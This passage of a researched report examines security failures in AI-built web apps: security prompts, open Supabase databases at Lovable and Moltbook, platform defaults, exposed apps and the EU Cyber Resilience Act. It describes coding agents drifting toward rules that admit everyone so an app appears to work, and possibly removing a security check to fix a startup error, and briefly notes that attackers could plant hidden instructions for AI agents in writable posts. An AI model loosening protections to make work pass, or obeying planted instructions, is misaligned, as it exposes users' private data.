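The guidelines included a limit on failed logins, and by the end all five combinations had added one. The guidelines did not mention this header, and only two of the five added it, so stronger models may go somewhat beyond the list. The counts are tiny, but they suggest that a request works mainly for the settings it names, and "secure", the one word the physiotherapist could be expected to add, does not name any.

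The largest test, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), uses newer models. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 built 100 small web apps each, once with a plain request and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Scanners reported about 20 findings per app for both agents without the paragraph, and about a third fewer with it. Most of the reduction was in findings about headers, cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much, so newer models still neglect these unless somebody asks.

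These are unverified scanner reports, and many are minor. The paragraph also listed much of what the scanners check for, including security headers. It did not mention login limits, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether newer models add them.

The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of packages that an app declared, from about three to more than six. Some of them supported unneeded features. In 38 pairs of JavaScript apps whose specification involved no user accounts, 36 of the apps requested with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those requested without it.

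More packages brought more known vulnerabilities. Serious weaknesses in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about their packages rose from 198 to 344. Three packages, including bcrypt, accounted for all the warnings that came from newly added packages. The flaws were in tools that help to install these packages, and visitors to the site may be unable to reach them, so the warnings probably overstate the danger. Twelve of the apps used substitutes that do the same job without those tools, and none of the 12 had a serious package warning. Andročec noticed this pattern only after the experiment, but it suggests that a good request should name safe packages as well as protections, and the physiotherapist can't write such a request.

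### Who would install the instructions

The industry group OpenSSF (2025) publishes a guide to instructions for AI coding assistants, with sample text that experts wrote for other people to use. The text goes into a file that the agent reads at the start of every task, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. The instructions are to check what visitors type, keep passwords out of the code, use established packages for logins, prefer safe defaults and always include security headers.

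Much of the guide's advice appears sound, and evidence supports some of it. The guide recommends asking the model to find problems in its answer and then, in a second request, to fix them, much like the self-audit in Singh's test. It advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, because in some experiments this made no difference or made the code worse. But the sample text doesn't mention limiting login attempts. Judging by Singh's results, an agent that followed it would probably add the headers but might still allow unlimited login attempts.

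The guide is also written for programmers. The sample covers C, Rust, Java, mobile apps and cloud servers, and OpenSSF warns that pasting in irrelevant parts makes unnecessary or even incorrect code more likely. Somebody therefore has to choose the relevant parts, but the physiotherapist doesn't know which language her site is written in. Balter and Wheeler (2025), in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, mention the easier option of having the assistant read the guide itself. She could do that if she had heard of the guide, but it reaches only people who already suspect that security needs separate instructions. The maker of the agent or app builder could install suitable instructions for all users.

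Software can also select the security requirements. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) distinguishes a model that can't write a protection from one that was never told the protection was required. Farinha connected Claude models to a service that reads the task, picks the matching requirements from a security manual and gives them to the model before it writes any code. On 59 short Python tasks, the number of solutions that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46. As with Vero's reminders, the model could already write many of the protections it had left out.

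On the 28 back ends in BaxBench, the gain was less clear. The share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21. The number that both worked and resisted every attack rose from 17 to 18, a difference that chance could explain. Farinha wrote the manual and ran each task once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Some of the lost programs failed because they were stricter than the tests allowed. One rejected the test's password, "pass1", as too short, and another would not start because its secret key had only 11 characters. On the physiotherapist's site, both checks would be reasonable. But she would see only an app that won't start, and if she asked the agent to fix it, the agent might remove the check.

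## How Lovable apps and Moltbook left their databases open

If the database behind a site has no access rules, an attacker can skip the login and retrieve records directly from the database without guessing a password. Researchers could do this with 170 apps built on Lovable in 2025 and with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in early 2026. The Lovable apps and Moltbook all kept their data in Supabase, a hosted database service.

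### An app that runs in the browser

On a traditional website, only the site's own server connects to the database, and it sends visitors only what they are allowed to see. Most Lovable apps of early 2025 had no such server. Palmer explains in *CVE-2025-48757* that the app ran in the visitor's browser and sent requests straight to the database. This saves a lot of work because Supabase automatically gives each table a web address through which a program can read and change it.

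A Supabase project has public and secret keys. The public key, which Supabase now calls "publishable", is part of the code that every visitor's browser downloads. It mainly identifies the project a request is for. A secret key overrides the access rules, so it must stay on a server. A public key in a page's code is not a flaw, but it lets any visitor send requests to the database, so only row-level security protects the data from strangers.

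With row-level security switched on, the database tests a condition for each row before it returns the row. Suppose the physiotherapist lets patients log in and read the notes on their own treatment, and the notes table looks like this:

| Row | Owner | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Knee, six weeks after surgery |
| 2 | Ben | Back pain, off work with depression |
| 3 | Carla | Pelvic floor exercises after childbirth |

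When Ana opens her page, her browser asks for the rows whose owner is Ana, and she sees row 1. A stranger can use the browser's built-in tools to copy such a request, remove the part about the owner, and ask for every row. What he gets depends on the rules:

| Rules on the table | What Ana's page shows | What a stranger without an account can read |
|---|---|---|
| None (row-level security off) | Row 1 | All three rows |
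| A rule that admits everyone | Row 1 | All three rows |
| A rule that admits only the owner | Row 1 | Nothing |

The rule that admits everyone has the condition "true", so every row passes. The owner-only rule compares the row's owner with the identity in the visitor's login token. If Ana edited her request to ask for every row, she would get only her own notes with the owner-only rule in place, but all three notes without it.

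The physiotherapist owns none of the rows, so the owner-only rule would leave her page empty until the agent added another rule for her account. Switching on row-level security without writing any rules is stricter still, because the database then blocks everyone who uses the public key. An agent can remove both problems with a rule that admits everyone, and the app will then appear to work perfectly, which is why the agent's loop creates a bias towards lax rules.

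Even a careful agent can get the rules wrong in several ways. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* explains that reading and changing data need separate conditions, so strangers may be able to alter a table they can't read. Palmer adds that the rules apply to whole rows. The booking page has to show visitors which slots are taken. If the patient's name is in the same row as the time, a rule that lets visitors read the time also lets them read the name, even though the page never displays it. The agent would have to put the names in another table or restrict that column separately.

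Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, quotes the security executive Alex Stamos, who thinks the odds of setting up direct database access correctly are "extremely low". With a server in between, the agent can write ordinary code that checks each request, and the database doesn't have to accept requests from the whole internet, though this doesn't guarantee safety.

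### Linkable and the showcase apps

Matt Palmer found the problem on 20 March 2025 while looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned people's LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Palmer writes in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that he changed one of the page's requests and got back the whole table of users, including the email addresses of about 500 people. The site lacked row-level security. Palmer first thought the mistake was the exposed key, but that key was public by design. When he reported the problem on X, Lovable denied there was one, then deleted its posts and the site, which later returned with a $2 fee.

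The next day, Palmer and his colleague Kody Low checked whether other apps had the same fault. They got a full list of the apps in Launched, Lovable's showcase, because its database was open too. Their script visited the home page of each of the 1,645 apps, recorded the requests that the page sent to outside services, and changed each request to fetch all the data at the address it was sent to. It found 303 inadequately protected addresses in 170 apps (10.3%). These addresses exposed names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services such as Google's Gemini. A stranger could have used the keys at the app owner's expense.

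The script checked only home pages and never logged in. The physiotherapist's home page would not need to request treatment notes, so the scan could have passed her site while the notes were open. The script may also have counted some harmless tables, such as product lists meant to be public, and Palmer does not explain how it distinguished these from tables that should have been private. The apps were also not a random sample. Showcase apps were presumably more polished than most Lovable projects, but also more likely to have real users whose data could leak.

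Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed on 24 March that it had received the email but, by his account, never answered it. On 14 April an engineer at the data company Palantir, working independently, posted that he had "hacked" several of the sites Lovable recommended. It took him 47 minutes, Albergotti reports, and he found home addresses and how much people owed. Palmer then notified Lovable again and gave it 45 days before he would publish. Lovable released a security scan on 24 April, and on 29 May Palmer made the flaw public as CVE-2025-48757.

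### What the first security scan missed

According to Palmer, Lovable's scan checked only whether a table had any row-level security rule. It would have warned the physiotherapist if the notes table had no rules, but not if the table had a rule that gave everyone access. A stranger could read the same three notes in either case.

Linkable was still open when Palmer tested it again on 24 May, after the scan's release. He writes that a Lovable employee was actively maintaining the site at the time. The database now seemed to restrict requests from logged-in users, but the restrictions vanished when he removed the part of the request that identified the user. He could then read other people's records, and he added his own record marked as paid, though he had paid nothing.

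In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined another app, a Lovable-hosted education tool that had drawn more than 100,000 views. Its access check was reversed, so it blocked logged-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that 18,697 user records were exposed, 4,538 of them student accounts. The reversed check was one of 16 vulnerabilities that Khan found, six of them critical, according to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*. A scan that tests only whether an access check exists would miss this flaw.

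Software can detect a rule whose condition is "true", and it can reasonably warn about one on any table that seems to hold personal data. Whether other rules are mistakes depends on what the app is for. A rule that lets every logged-in user read a table would suit a staff noticeboard, but on the notes table it would be almost as bad as no rule, because a booking site lets any stranger create an account. Software can't distinguish the two cases unless somebody has specified who should read the notes.

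### The dispute over the CVE

Palmer worked in developer relations at Replit, which competes with Lovable, and Albergotti thinks competition was a large part of Replit's motive for raising the issue. Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, accused Replit on X of bashing a smaller rival that had overtaken it. Palmer's conflict of interest is a reason for caution about his account of who replied to whom. It casts less doubt on the flaw itself, because the Palantir engineer found it independently and Lovable conceded on X that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be.

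The US government's National Vulnerability Database labels the entry "disputed" because Lovable holds that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application" (NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025)). An early copy of the entry, CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It has no note of the dispute, so Lovable apparently objected after the entry was published.

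A typical CVE entry lists the faulty versions of a product and the version that fixes them. Palmer lists no fixed version in this entry, because the mistakes are in each app's own rules. A tool that checks a site's packages against the CVE catalogue will therefore not find this flaw, and no update will remove it. Each app's owner has to correct the rules or have somebody else do it.

Lovable is right that only the app's owner can decide who should see what. But in the same thread on X in April 2025, it told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" and suggested a human security review for sensitive data. The physiotherapist would have had little reason to pay for a review after reading the first claim. In their first email to Lovable, Palmer and Low guessed that many users did not understand row-level security and did not know that their apps exposed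 anything.

### Moltbook

Moltbook became famous at the end of January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post and comment. Its founder wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He said that he had a vision for the technical architecture and AI built it.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found the public Supabase key in the page's code. They used the key to request a few rows from the table of agents, and the database returned the agents' names and access tokens. With row-level security in place, it should have returned an empty list or an error. The researchers also requested tables that did not exist, which produced error messages that hinted at the names of real ones. They found more tables through GraphQL, a query system that can also describe a database's structure. In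 total, about 4.75 million records were exposed.

The exposed Moltbook data included 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. Wiz also counted 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts in plain text, so a mistake in Moltbook's database could cost its users money at another company.

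Strangers could also change the data. Wiz tested this by editing an existing post on Moltbook. An attacker could have put hidden instructions for AI agents into popular posts, where thousands of agents would have read them. On a clinic's site, write access could be more dangerous than a leak. A stranger could cancel appointments or alter a note about a patient's operation, which the physiotherapist uses to choose exercises.

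The addresses of Moltbook's files indicate that it used Next.js, which can run code on a server. This didn't protect the database, because it also accepted requests from outside the site. An agent that builds a server still has to block direct requests to the database.

The repair took less than three hours, but it needed four rounds:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports that the table of agents is open |
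| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | It closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change every post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

Wiz traces the whole exposure to "a single Supabase configuration setting". That describes the type of mistake, but row-level security has to be switched on for each table, and reading and writing need separate rules. After the first round of fixes, the original fault was gone and the site still worked, so the founder could easily have believed he was finished if he had no outside help. The physiotherapist would not have a security company testing her database after each repair.

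Closing the tables also could not remove copies that somebody might already have made. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently discovered the same opening, so it was not hard to find. A stolen token keeps working until the site replaces it, even if the database's rules have changed.

### New defaults at Supabase

In 2025, Supabase already turned on row-level security by default, but only for tables that people created in its dashboard. Agents usually create tables with written commands, and row-level security stayed off for those tables unless the commands turned it on. In its review of that year, Supabase (2026) describes two measures that help users who know what row-level security is. One is an option that turns it on automatically however a table is created, and the other is emails that warn owners about unprotected tables.

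Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) set dates in March and April after which the public key could no longer fetch a full description of a project's tables. GraphQL was to be off by default in new projects from 18 May. These changes make it harder for a stranger to find out which tables exist, but a stranger can still guess a common name such as "users" and access that table if it is unprotected.

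The most important change is that the public key can no longer reach a new table by default. Previously, it could reach any table created in the usual place as soon as the table existed. Now somebody must first add a "grant", a permission that lets a class of users, such as visitors who have not logged in, use the table. Row-level security then controls which rows they get. Supabase (2026) introduced this as an option on 28 April, began making it the default for new projects on 30 May, and scheduled it for all existing projects on 30 October. The security vendor Abbi Labs confirms that the October change is in force. Supabase says it made the change because a person used to review each new table, whereas agents now create many tables that nobody reviews.

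If an agent creates the notes table today without setting up security, the app gets an error and strangers can't read the data. The mistake that used to expose data now stops the app from working, so the agent notices it.

The agent may still fix the missing access in an unsafe way. Supabase's error message includes the command that would grant the access, so that an agent can correct itself. In Supabase's example, the command gives read access to "anon", which stands for everyone who has not logged in. An agent that ran it without switching on row-level security would let anyone read the notes table, as under the old default. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the rules as one step, and it offers a skill with instructions for agents on handling grants. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents complete all three parts when they get this error.

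The new default also doesn't apply to existing tables, which keep the access they had so that running apps don't break. A database that was open in 2025 therefore stays open until the app's owner restricts access.

### A better scan at Lovable

Since 1 June 2026, Lovable has automatically run a 10-to-15-second scan of every app before publication (Lovable (2026)). The scan now covers the gap that Palmer criticised. Lovable's current documentation lists two separate faults that the scan can report: a table without row-level security and "a rule that lets everyone in".

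Lovable's deeper check, unlike the automatic one, reads the app's code and looks at who can perform which actions, so it has a better chance of catching a reversed access check like the one in the education tool. It is free and takes a few minutes, but it normally runs only when a user starts it or, on the most expensive plans, on a schedule. Lovable recommends it to anyone who handles sensitive user data.

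If the automatic check finds a critical problem when the physiotherapist tries to publish an app that uses Lovable's built-in backend, she can have Lovable fix it or publish anyway. Asking Lovable to fix it requires no knowledge of databases. An administrator can remove the option to publish anyway, and it is off by default in new workspaces for large companies. Lovable still tells users that they are responsible for their app's security.

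### Whether the later scans show an effect

Scans of live sites since then have found lower rates than Palmer's 10.3%. In June 2026, Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* reported fully readable tables on 39 of 1,072 sites that used Supabase, or 3.6%. It also lists 172 sites where strangers could delete records, but that number is doubtful because Symbiotic, which sells security tools, says it changed no data and checked only whether the database responded. A database can respond normally to a delete request even when its rules prevent the request from deleting anything.

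The security company UpGuard published a much larger scan in September. It could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in, and more than half contained personal data (Loupia, 2026, *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*). Abbi Labs says UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites, which puts the share at roughly 5%. UpGuard blames apps built by AI coding agents. In November, a study by Crissy Field found email addresses that anyone could retrieve on 7,403 Lovable sites (Dobler, 2026, *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen*). *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) describes what is probably the same study and puts the number of apps analysed at 159,041. If so, a little under 5% of them exposed email addresses.

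The drop from 10% to around 5% is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new defaults work, because the scans measured different things. Palmer counted any inadequately protected address in a showcase app, UpGuard queried each site's database for a table called "users", and Crissy Field's figure covers only email addresses. A narrower scan would find fewer exposed apps even if security hadn't improved. The number of apps has also grown so much that a smaller exposed share can mean many more exposed people.

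Timing also makes the effect of the new defaults hard to measure. UpGuard's scan came out before Supabase's October change, and apps whose tables date from before the change will show up as open in every future scan until their owners act. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare apps whose tables were created before 30 May 2026 with apps whose tables were created after it. No published scan seems to have done this. Pluto Security, which also sells protection for AI-built apps, reports that incorrect or incomplete rules are still the most common vulnerability it finds in them, even where row-level security is on by default. If that is right, the new defaults may mostly reduce the number of tables with no rules, without fixing those whose rules give the wrong people access.

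## Apps that are public by default, and who must set safe defaults

Some AI-built apps are public and have no login, so anyone with the right address can open them. Reading the open databases behind Lovable apps and Moltbook took more work, because a stranger had to copy a key and write a request. In May 2026 the Israeli security company RedAccess reported finding 380,000 publicly reachable "assets" (apps and other web content) made or hosted with Lovable, Base44, Replit and the hosting service Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* and WIRED both covered the finding.

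### How RedAccess found the apps

RedAccess was researching "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without permission, for its customers. All four companies host customers' apps on the companies' own domains unless a customer supplies another one. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of WIRED's report, the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms and found thousands of apps almost immediately.

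The search missed apps on their owners' own domains, and RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, thinks there are probably thousands more of these. The search also showed that not advertising an app's address gives little protection. If the physiotherapist published a page of treatment notes and sent the link only to a colleague, a search engine might still list the page.

The reports disagree about how many of the assets exposed sensitive data. Axios wrote that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. According to PPC Land, more than 5,000 had essentially no login or other protection, and close to 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data. RedAccess's own article in The Hacker News (2026) largely settles the question by reporting that roughly 5,000 of the assets looked corporate and more than 2,000 of these held sensitive data. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security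 crisis CIOs can't ignore* gives the same split, so Axios seems to have mistakenly described all the corporate-looking assets as containing sensitive data.

Two thousand is about 0.5% of 380,000, but that isn't the share of apps with a privacy problem. Many of the 380,000 were probably meant to be public, and the published counts don't cover private data in apps that didn't look corporate, which might include a site for a one-person clinic.

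### What the journalists could confirm

Axios checked several of the exposed apps itself. One listed a health company's active clinical trials across the UK, another contained a cabinet supplier's full conversations with customers, and a third showed internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. RedAccess also reported a hospital app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and an app with conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children.

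WIRED confirmed that several apps were live but could not be certain their data were real. Security researcher Joel Margolis told the magazine that such data might be placeholders or test records. Wix, which owns Base44, said two of WIRED's examples looked like test sites or contained AI-generated data. But RedAccess says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that they had exposed data. Some of the apps Axios saw were no longer public a few days later, after the companies had heard about them. The exposure was real, but the figure of 2,000 is RedAccess's own judgement, and app owners have confirmed only a small part of it.

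RedAccess sells a product for monitoring apps like these, and its description of the worst cases has become stronger. According to PPC Land's account of the WIRED report, a small number of apps would have let a visitor become an administrator. According to RedAccess's later article for The Hacker News, the exposed apps "often" granted administrator access to anyone who reached the address.

### The companies' replies

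Netlify did not reply to Axios or WIRED. The other three companies objected to parts of the report, but none denied that the apps were reachable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. He also complained that RedAccess had given Replit less than 24 hours before going to the press. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* includes a longer version of his reply, in which he accepted a responsibility to provide tools for making secure apps and to educate customers, and pointed to two new security products.

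Lovable said that RedAccess had sent no addresses that Lovable could investigate. It added that an app's configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility", as it had argued when disputing the CVE about open databases. Base44 also said that RedAccess had withheld the addresses, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. RedAccess showed WIRED anonymised messages in which Base44 users thanked it for warning them.

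The most important disagreement is about what owners had to do to expose their data. Wix's spokesperson, Blake Brodie, says that switching off Base44's access controls is a deliberate action. RedAccess told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. Both statements can be true, because Axios does not name the tools with public defaults and Base44 may not be one of them. The default matters a great deal for blame, because an owner whose app was public from the start may not have known there was a setting to change, while an owner whose app started out private chose to expose it.

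### When an app should be public

Brodie compared a public app to a public web page, and she is right that being public is not in itself a fault. The physiotherapist's booking page has to be open to people who have never met her. The setting is a fault only if it lets in people she didn't mean to admit, which is hard to detect from outside. A class timetable for patients and a staff rota may look almost the same, and only the clinic knows which one it meant to publish.

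The comparison is weaker for internal tools. People who make a web page usually expect strangers to read it, but someone who builds a rota for three colleagues may think of it as more like a document on her laptop, which is private until she shares it.

Zvi compares the exposed apps to earlier leaks from Amazon's S3 storage service that revealed data from companies such as Verizon. Customers had chosen the wrong settings, but many people in the security industry also blamed Amazon for making the mistake easy. PPC Land argues that when thousands of users make the same mistake, the default is partly to blame. This is a good argument if the default was public, but the reports don't establish that for any of the tools.

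### Private by default in ChatGPT Sites

OpenAI's ChatGPT Sites, which builds and hosts small websites and apps from a description, makes new sites private by default. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, only the owner and, in a company workspace, the administrators can open a new site. The owner can then share it with people she invites, everyone in the workspace, or the public. To make it public, she has to select "Public" and then "Publish". In workspaces for large companies, the "Public" option is missing until an administrator enables it.

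Invited visitors must sign in with the account that received the invitation, so a forwarded link doesn't let a stranger in. The table shows how each default would affect three things the physiotherapist might build.

| What she builds | Public by default | Private by default |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting list for her own use | Anyone with the address can open it | Only she can open it |
| A page where patients book appointments | It works as intended | Patients can't open it until she changes the setting |
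| One site for both booking and treatment notes | Only the site's own login and database rules protect the notes | The same, once she has made the site public |

The private default helps most with the waiting list, which should be private and stays that way if she does nothing. Many of the apps that RedAccess found also seem to have been ones that should be private, including a couple's plan for a holiday in Belgium. The default does cause a failure on the booking page, but she will notice it and can correct it without doing any harm.

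The private default helps least with the combined site. The sharing setting determines who can open the site, and OpenAI warns that a login inside the site has its own controls. To let new patients book, the physiotherapist would make the whole site public, and the default would no longer protect the notes. It would still protect them if she kept the notes on a private site and took bookings on a separate public one, but she or her agent would have to think of that.

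Restricting the site to invited patients would not be enough either, because one patient might still see another's notes. OpenAI recommends logging in with a second authorised account to check that it shows only the intended records. The physiotherapist could do this herself. The check would reveal a page that displays too much, but it would not reveal an open database.

OpenAI also forbids sites from processing sensitive data such as protected health information, so the treatment notes should not be on the site. OpenAI can take down a site that may break its rules, but its instructions describe no check that would stop her from adding the notes, so she might learn of the rule only after breaking it.

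Nobody seems to have published a scan of ChatGPT Sites like the one RedAccess did for the other services, so it is unclear how much private data the default has kept off the web, or how many owners switch to "Public" after someone tells them a link doesn't work.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

OpenAI chose its default voluntarily, but the European Union will soon require secure defaults for many products. Its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and places most duties on the manufacturer.

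The Act requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product. The Act does not list the right settings, so the manufacturer has to work them out from a risk assessment that considers the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. The Act also requires protection from unauthorised access, so a notes app that anyone could open by default would be hard to justify.

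The Act also requires "due diligence" when a manufacturer builds third-party components into a product, so that they don't compromise its security. This includes free, open-source packages like those that agents install from npm. The Act's introductory text suggests several checks, of which a manufacturer should carry out one or more:

- whether the component has a CE marking, by which its manufacturer declares that it meets the Act's requirements
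- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether a public database lists vulnerabilities in it
- further security tests, where the risk calls for them

These checks would catch many of the old versions that models write from memory. A newly registered package under an invented name would also stand out because it would have no update history. But the hijacked version of axios would have passed the second and third checks on the morning it appeared.

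After the sale, the manufacturer must still keep a list of at least the product's direct dependencies and fix vulnerabilities in the product, including its components, normally for at least five years. An agent that checks versions only while building an app would not satisfy these duties.

Neither duty applies yet. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to the law firm CMS, but most of its requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the same date. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Jones Day (2026) notes that this duty also covers products already on the market.

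For the other duties, a product already on the market in December 2027 is exempt until someone substantially modifies it. The introductory text gives the example of adding an input field, which may require checking what people type into it. Vibe-coded apps change whenever their owners ask for another feature, so many could lose the exemption quickly.

### Whether the booking site falls under the Act

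The booking site would almost certainly not fall under the Act, even if the physiotherapist worked in the EU. The Act's introductory text excludes websites that don't support the functions of a product. The European Commission published more precise guidance on 27 July 2026, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises. An app that people install on their phones is a product under the Act, but a web app that they use only through a browser is not, unless it supports such a product. The Act doesn't normally cover progressive web apps either, which are websites that can behave much like installed apps.

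The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently. Whether the rules cover an app doesn't depend on how sensitive its data are or where its code runs. Most Lovable apps of early 2025 ran in the visitor's browser, and the rules still wouldn't cover them.

Suppose the physiotherapist asks her agent to turn the site into a phone app, which she gives to her patients for free. The Act covers even free products if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and an app for a practice that charges its patients probably qualifies. She would probably also be the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name. Addleshaw Goddard confirms that a person who assembles other people's components into a new product is responsible for the whole product.

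The Act would then cover the database as well. It covers remote data processing if the manufacturer is responsible for developing it and the product needs it to work. One official example is a mobile app that needs access to a database. So the Act would cover a missing access rule on the notes table once patients installed the app, but not while they used a browser.

As a manufacturer, she would have to give the authorities a risk assessment, technical documentation and a declaration that the app met the requirements. The Act exempts very small businesses from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not from these duties. An agent could draft all the documents, but she would be vouching for statements she could not check.

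Most of the apps in RedAccess's report would be outside the Act because people used them through a browser. Many were also internal tools, and a company that uses its own tool internally isn't supplying it to the market.

### What the Act asks of agent makers and app builders

A coding agent that people install on their computers, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a software product. From December 2027 its maker will have to ship it with secure defaults, which could affect how much of the computer the agent can access and whether it updates plugins automatically. The Act is much less likely to cover the apps that the agent writes. Its requirements apply to the product a manufacturer puts on the market, which here is the agent. The physiotherapist publishes the booking site separately, under her own name. One could argue that building apps for non-experts is a foreseeable use of the agent,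 so the maker's risk assessment should consider it. But it would take much more to establish a duty to add a login limit to every site.

The reporting duty may already have applied to the tampered Claude Code extension described above, which appeared in Cursor's marketplace seven weeks after the duty began. Under the Act, an incident is severe if it leads to malicious code running on a user's systems. If the marketplace is legally part of the Cursor editor, Cursor's maker probably had to report the incident within 24 hours of learning about it and to inform the affected users.

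A browser-based app builder is a cloud service. Cloud services generally fall outside the Act and under an earlier EU directive on network security, which covers cloud providers of at least medium size. The Act's secure-default duty would therefore not normally apply to the visibility setting in Lovable or Replit. It might apply if the company also offered an installed program. For example, people can create ChatGPT Sites in OpenAI's desktop app, so the hosting behind those sites could count as remote processing that the app needs. If so, the Act might require something like the private default that OpenAI already has. No authority has had to decide this, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

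Anyone outside the Act must still follow other laws. The EU's data protection law covers the physiotherapist's patient records and has its own principle of data protection by design and by default. OpenAI tells site owners that they are responsible for complying with such laws. A separate directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects in their products, even when they were not at fault, and a lack of security updates can be a defect.

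### Who should be responsible

The best argument for holding the user responsible is that she knows things about the app that nobody else does. The physiotherapist decides what the app is for, collects her patients' data and benefits from the result. If Lovable were responsible for who can see each app, it would have to guess what each owner wanted or inspect what she had stored. The patients entrusted their records to the physiotherapist, and most have probably never heard of the company hosting the site.

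But this argument assumes that she made a choice. Margolis said these tools do what people ask and won't take extra steps to be secure unless somebody asks for that too. The missing login limits in apps built by agents are consistent with this. Zvi doubts that educating users can solve the problem. He told Axios that his mother builds with Lovable and is unlikely to think about role-based access, or giving different people different rights.

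App builders are in a better position to prevent the mistake. A builder can change the default for every new app and, because it hosts the apps, can also warn the owners of existing ones. Masad's point about the single click supports a private default at least as well as a public one. If changing the setting takes one click, a private default delays an owner who wants a public site by a few seconds, while a public default may expose other people's medical records before an owner who wanted privacy learns that the setting exists.

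A builder can't prevent everything, though, because users who see the same warning every time may click past it. The company can also reasonably say that an owner who read a clear warning and published anyway bears much of the blame.

The agent's maker matters most when there is no app builder. If the physiotherapist uses Claude Code and puts the site on a general hosting service, only the agent is told what the site is for. Its maker could train or instruct it to ask who should see the notes before it writes the page. But the maker usually has no control over the site once the page is written, and it sells the same agent to professionals who want to choose their own settings. The framework's developers also influence the outcome through their defaults, but they don't learn what the app is for.

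When staff build apps for their jobs, employers can do some of the work of making them safe. In The Hacker News, RedAccess advises companies to ask employees what they have built, without treating it as an audit, and then to name approved platforms and set a minimum standard for logins. Will Bengtson, a security chief quoted by TechTarget, recommends giving employees an approved way to publish. A hospital could do all this, but a physiotherapist who works alone has no department to do it.

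Much of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. An app builder doesn't need to know anything about the clinic to keep a new site private until its owner opens it to others, so it's reasonable to expect the builder to do this for everyone. Who may read the treatment notes depends on the clinic, so the physiotherapist has to decide, but someone has to ask her in words she understands, such as "Should patients be able to read what you write about them?" It would be fair to hold her responsible for her answer, but much less fair if she never saw the setting.

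## Audits of published AI-built apps

RedAccess counted apps that anyone could open, but apps that require a login can also have security flaws that ordinary visitors don't notice. To find these flaws, auditors search the app's code or probe the running site. Unlike laboratory benchmarks, audits examine real apps and cover all of the agent's decisions, not only those a researcher chose to test.

The most thorough audit so far is by Deng and colleagues, whose examples include the sign-in code that never checked a password. They have revised their paper substantially, and other sources cite figures from different versions. For example, *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications*, a July 2026 blog post, uses an earlier version.

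| | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Apps collected | 10,517 | 9,041 |
| Share that AI had to have written | 85% | 90% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities in the audited apps | 1,471 | 1,186 |
| Audited apps with at least one | 90% | 91% |
| Vulnerabilities rated high or critical | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Most common types | Access control, cryptography, injection | Access control, injection, login |

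The main result, that about nine in ten live apps were vulnerable, hardly changed between versions. The share of serious vulnerabilities fell by 11 percentage points, so that figure is less dependable.

### How the researchers identified vibe-coded apps

The earlier version describes a search of the code-sharing site GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, such as a settings folder named ".claude". The search found 74,800 candidates. The researchers removed projects with almost no documentation, projects that were very small or very large, and anything that wasn't an app or a tool, which left 37,962.

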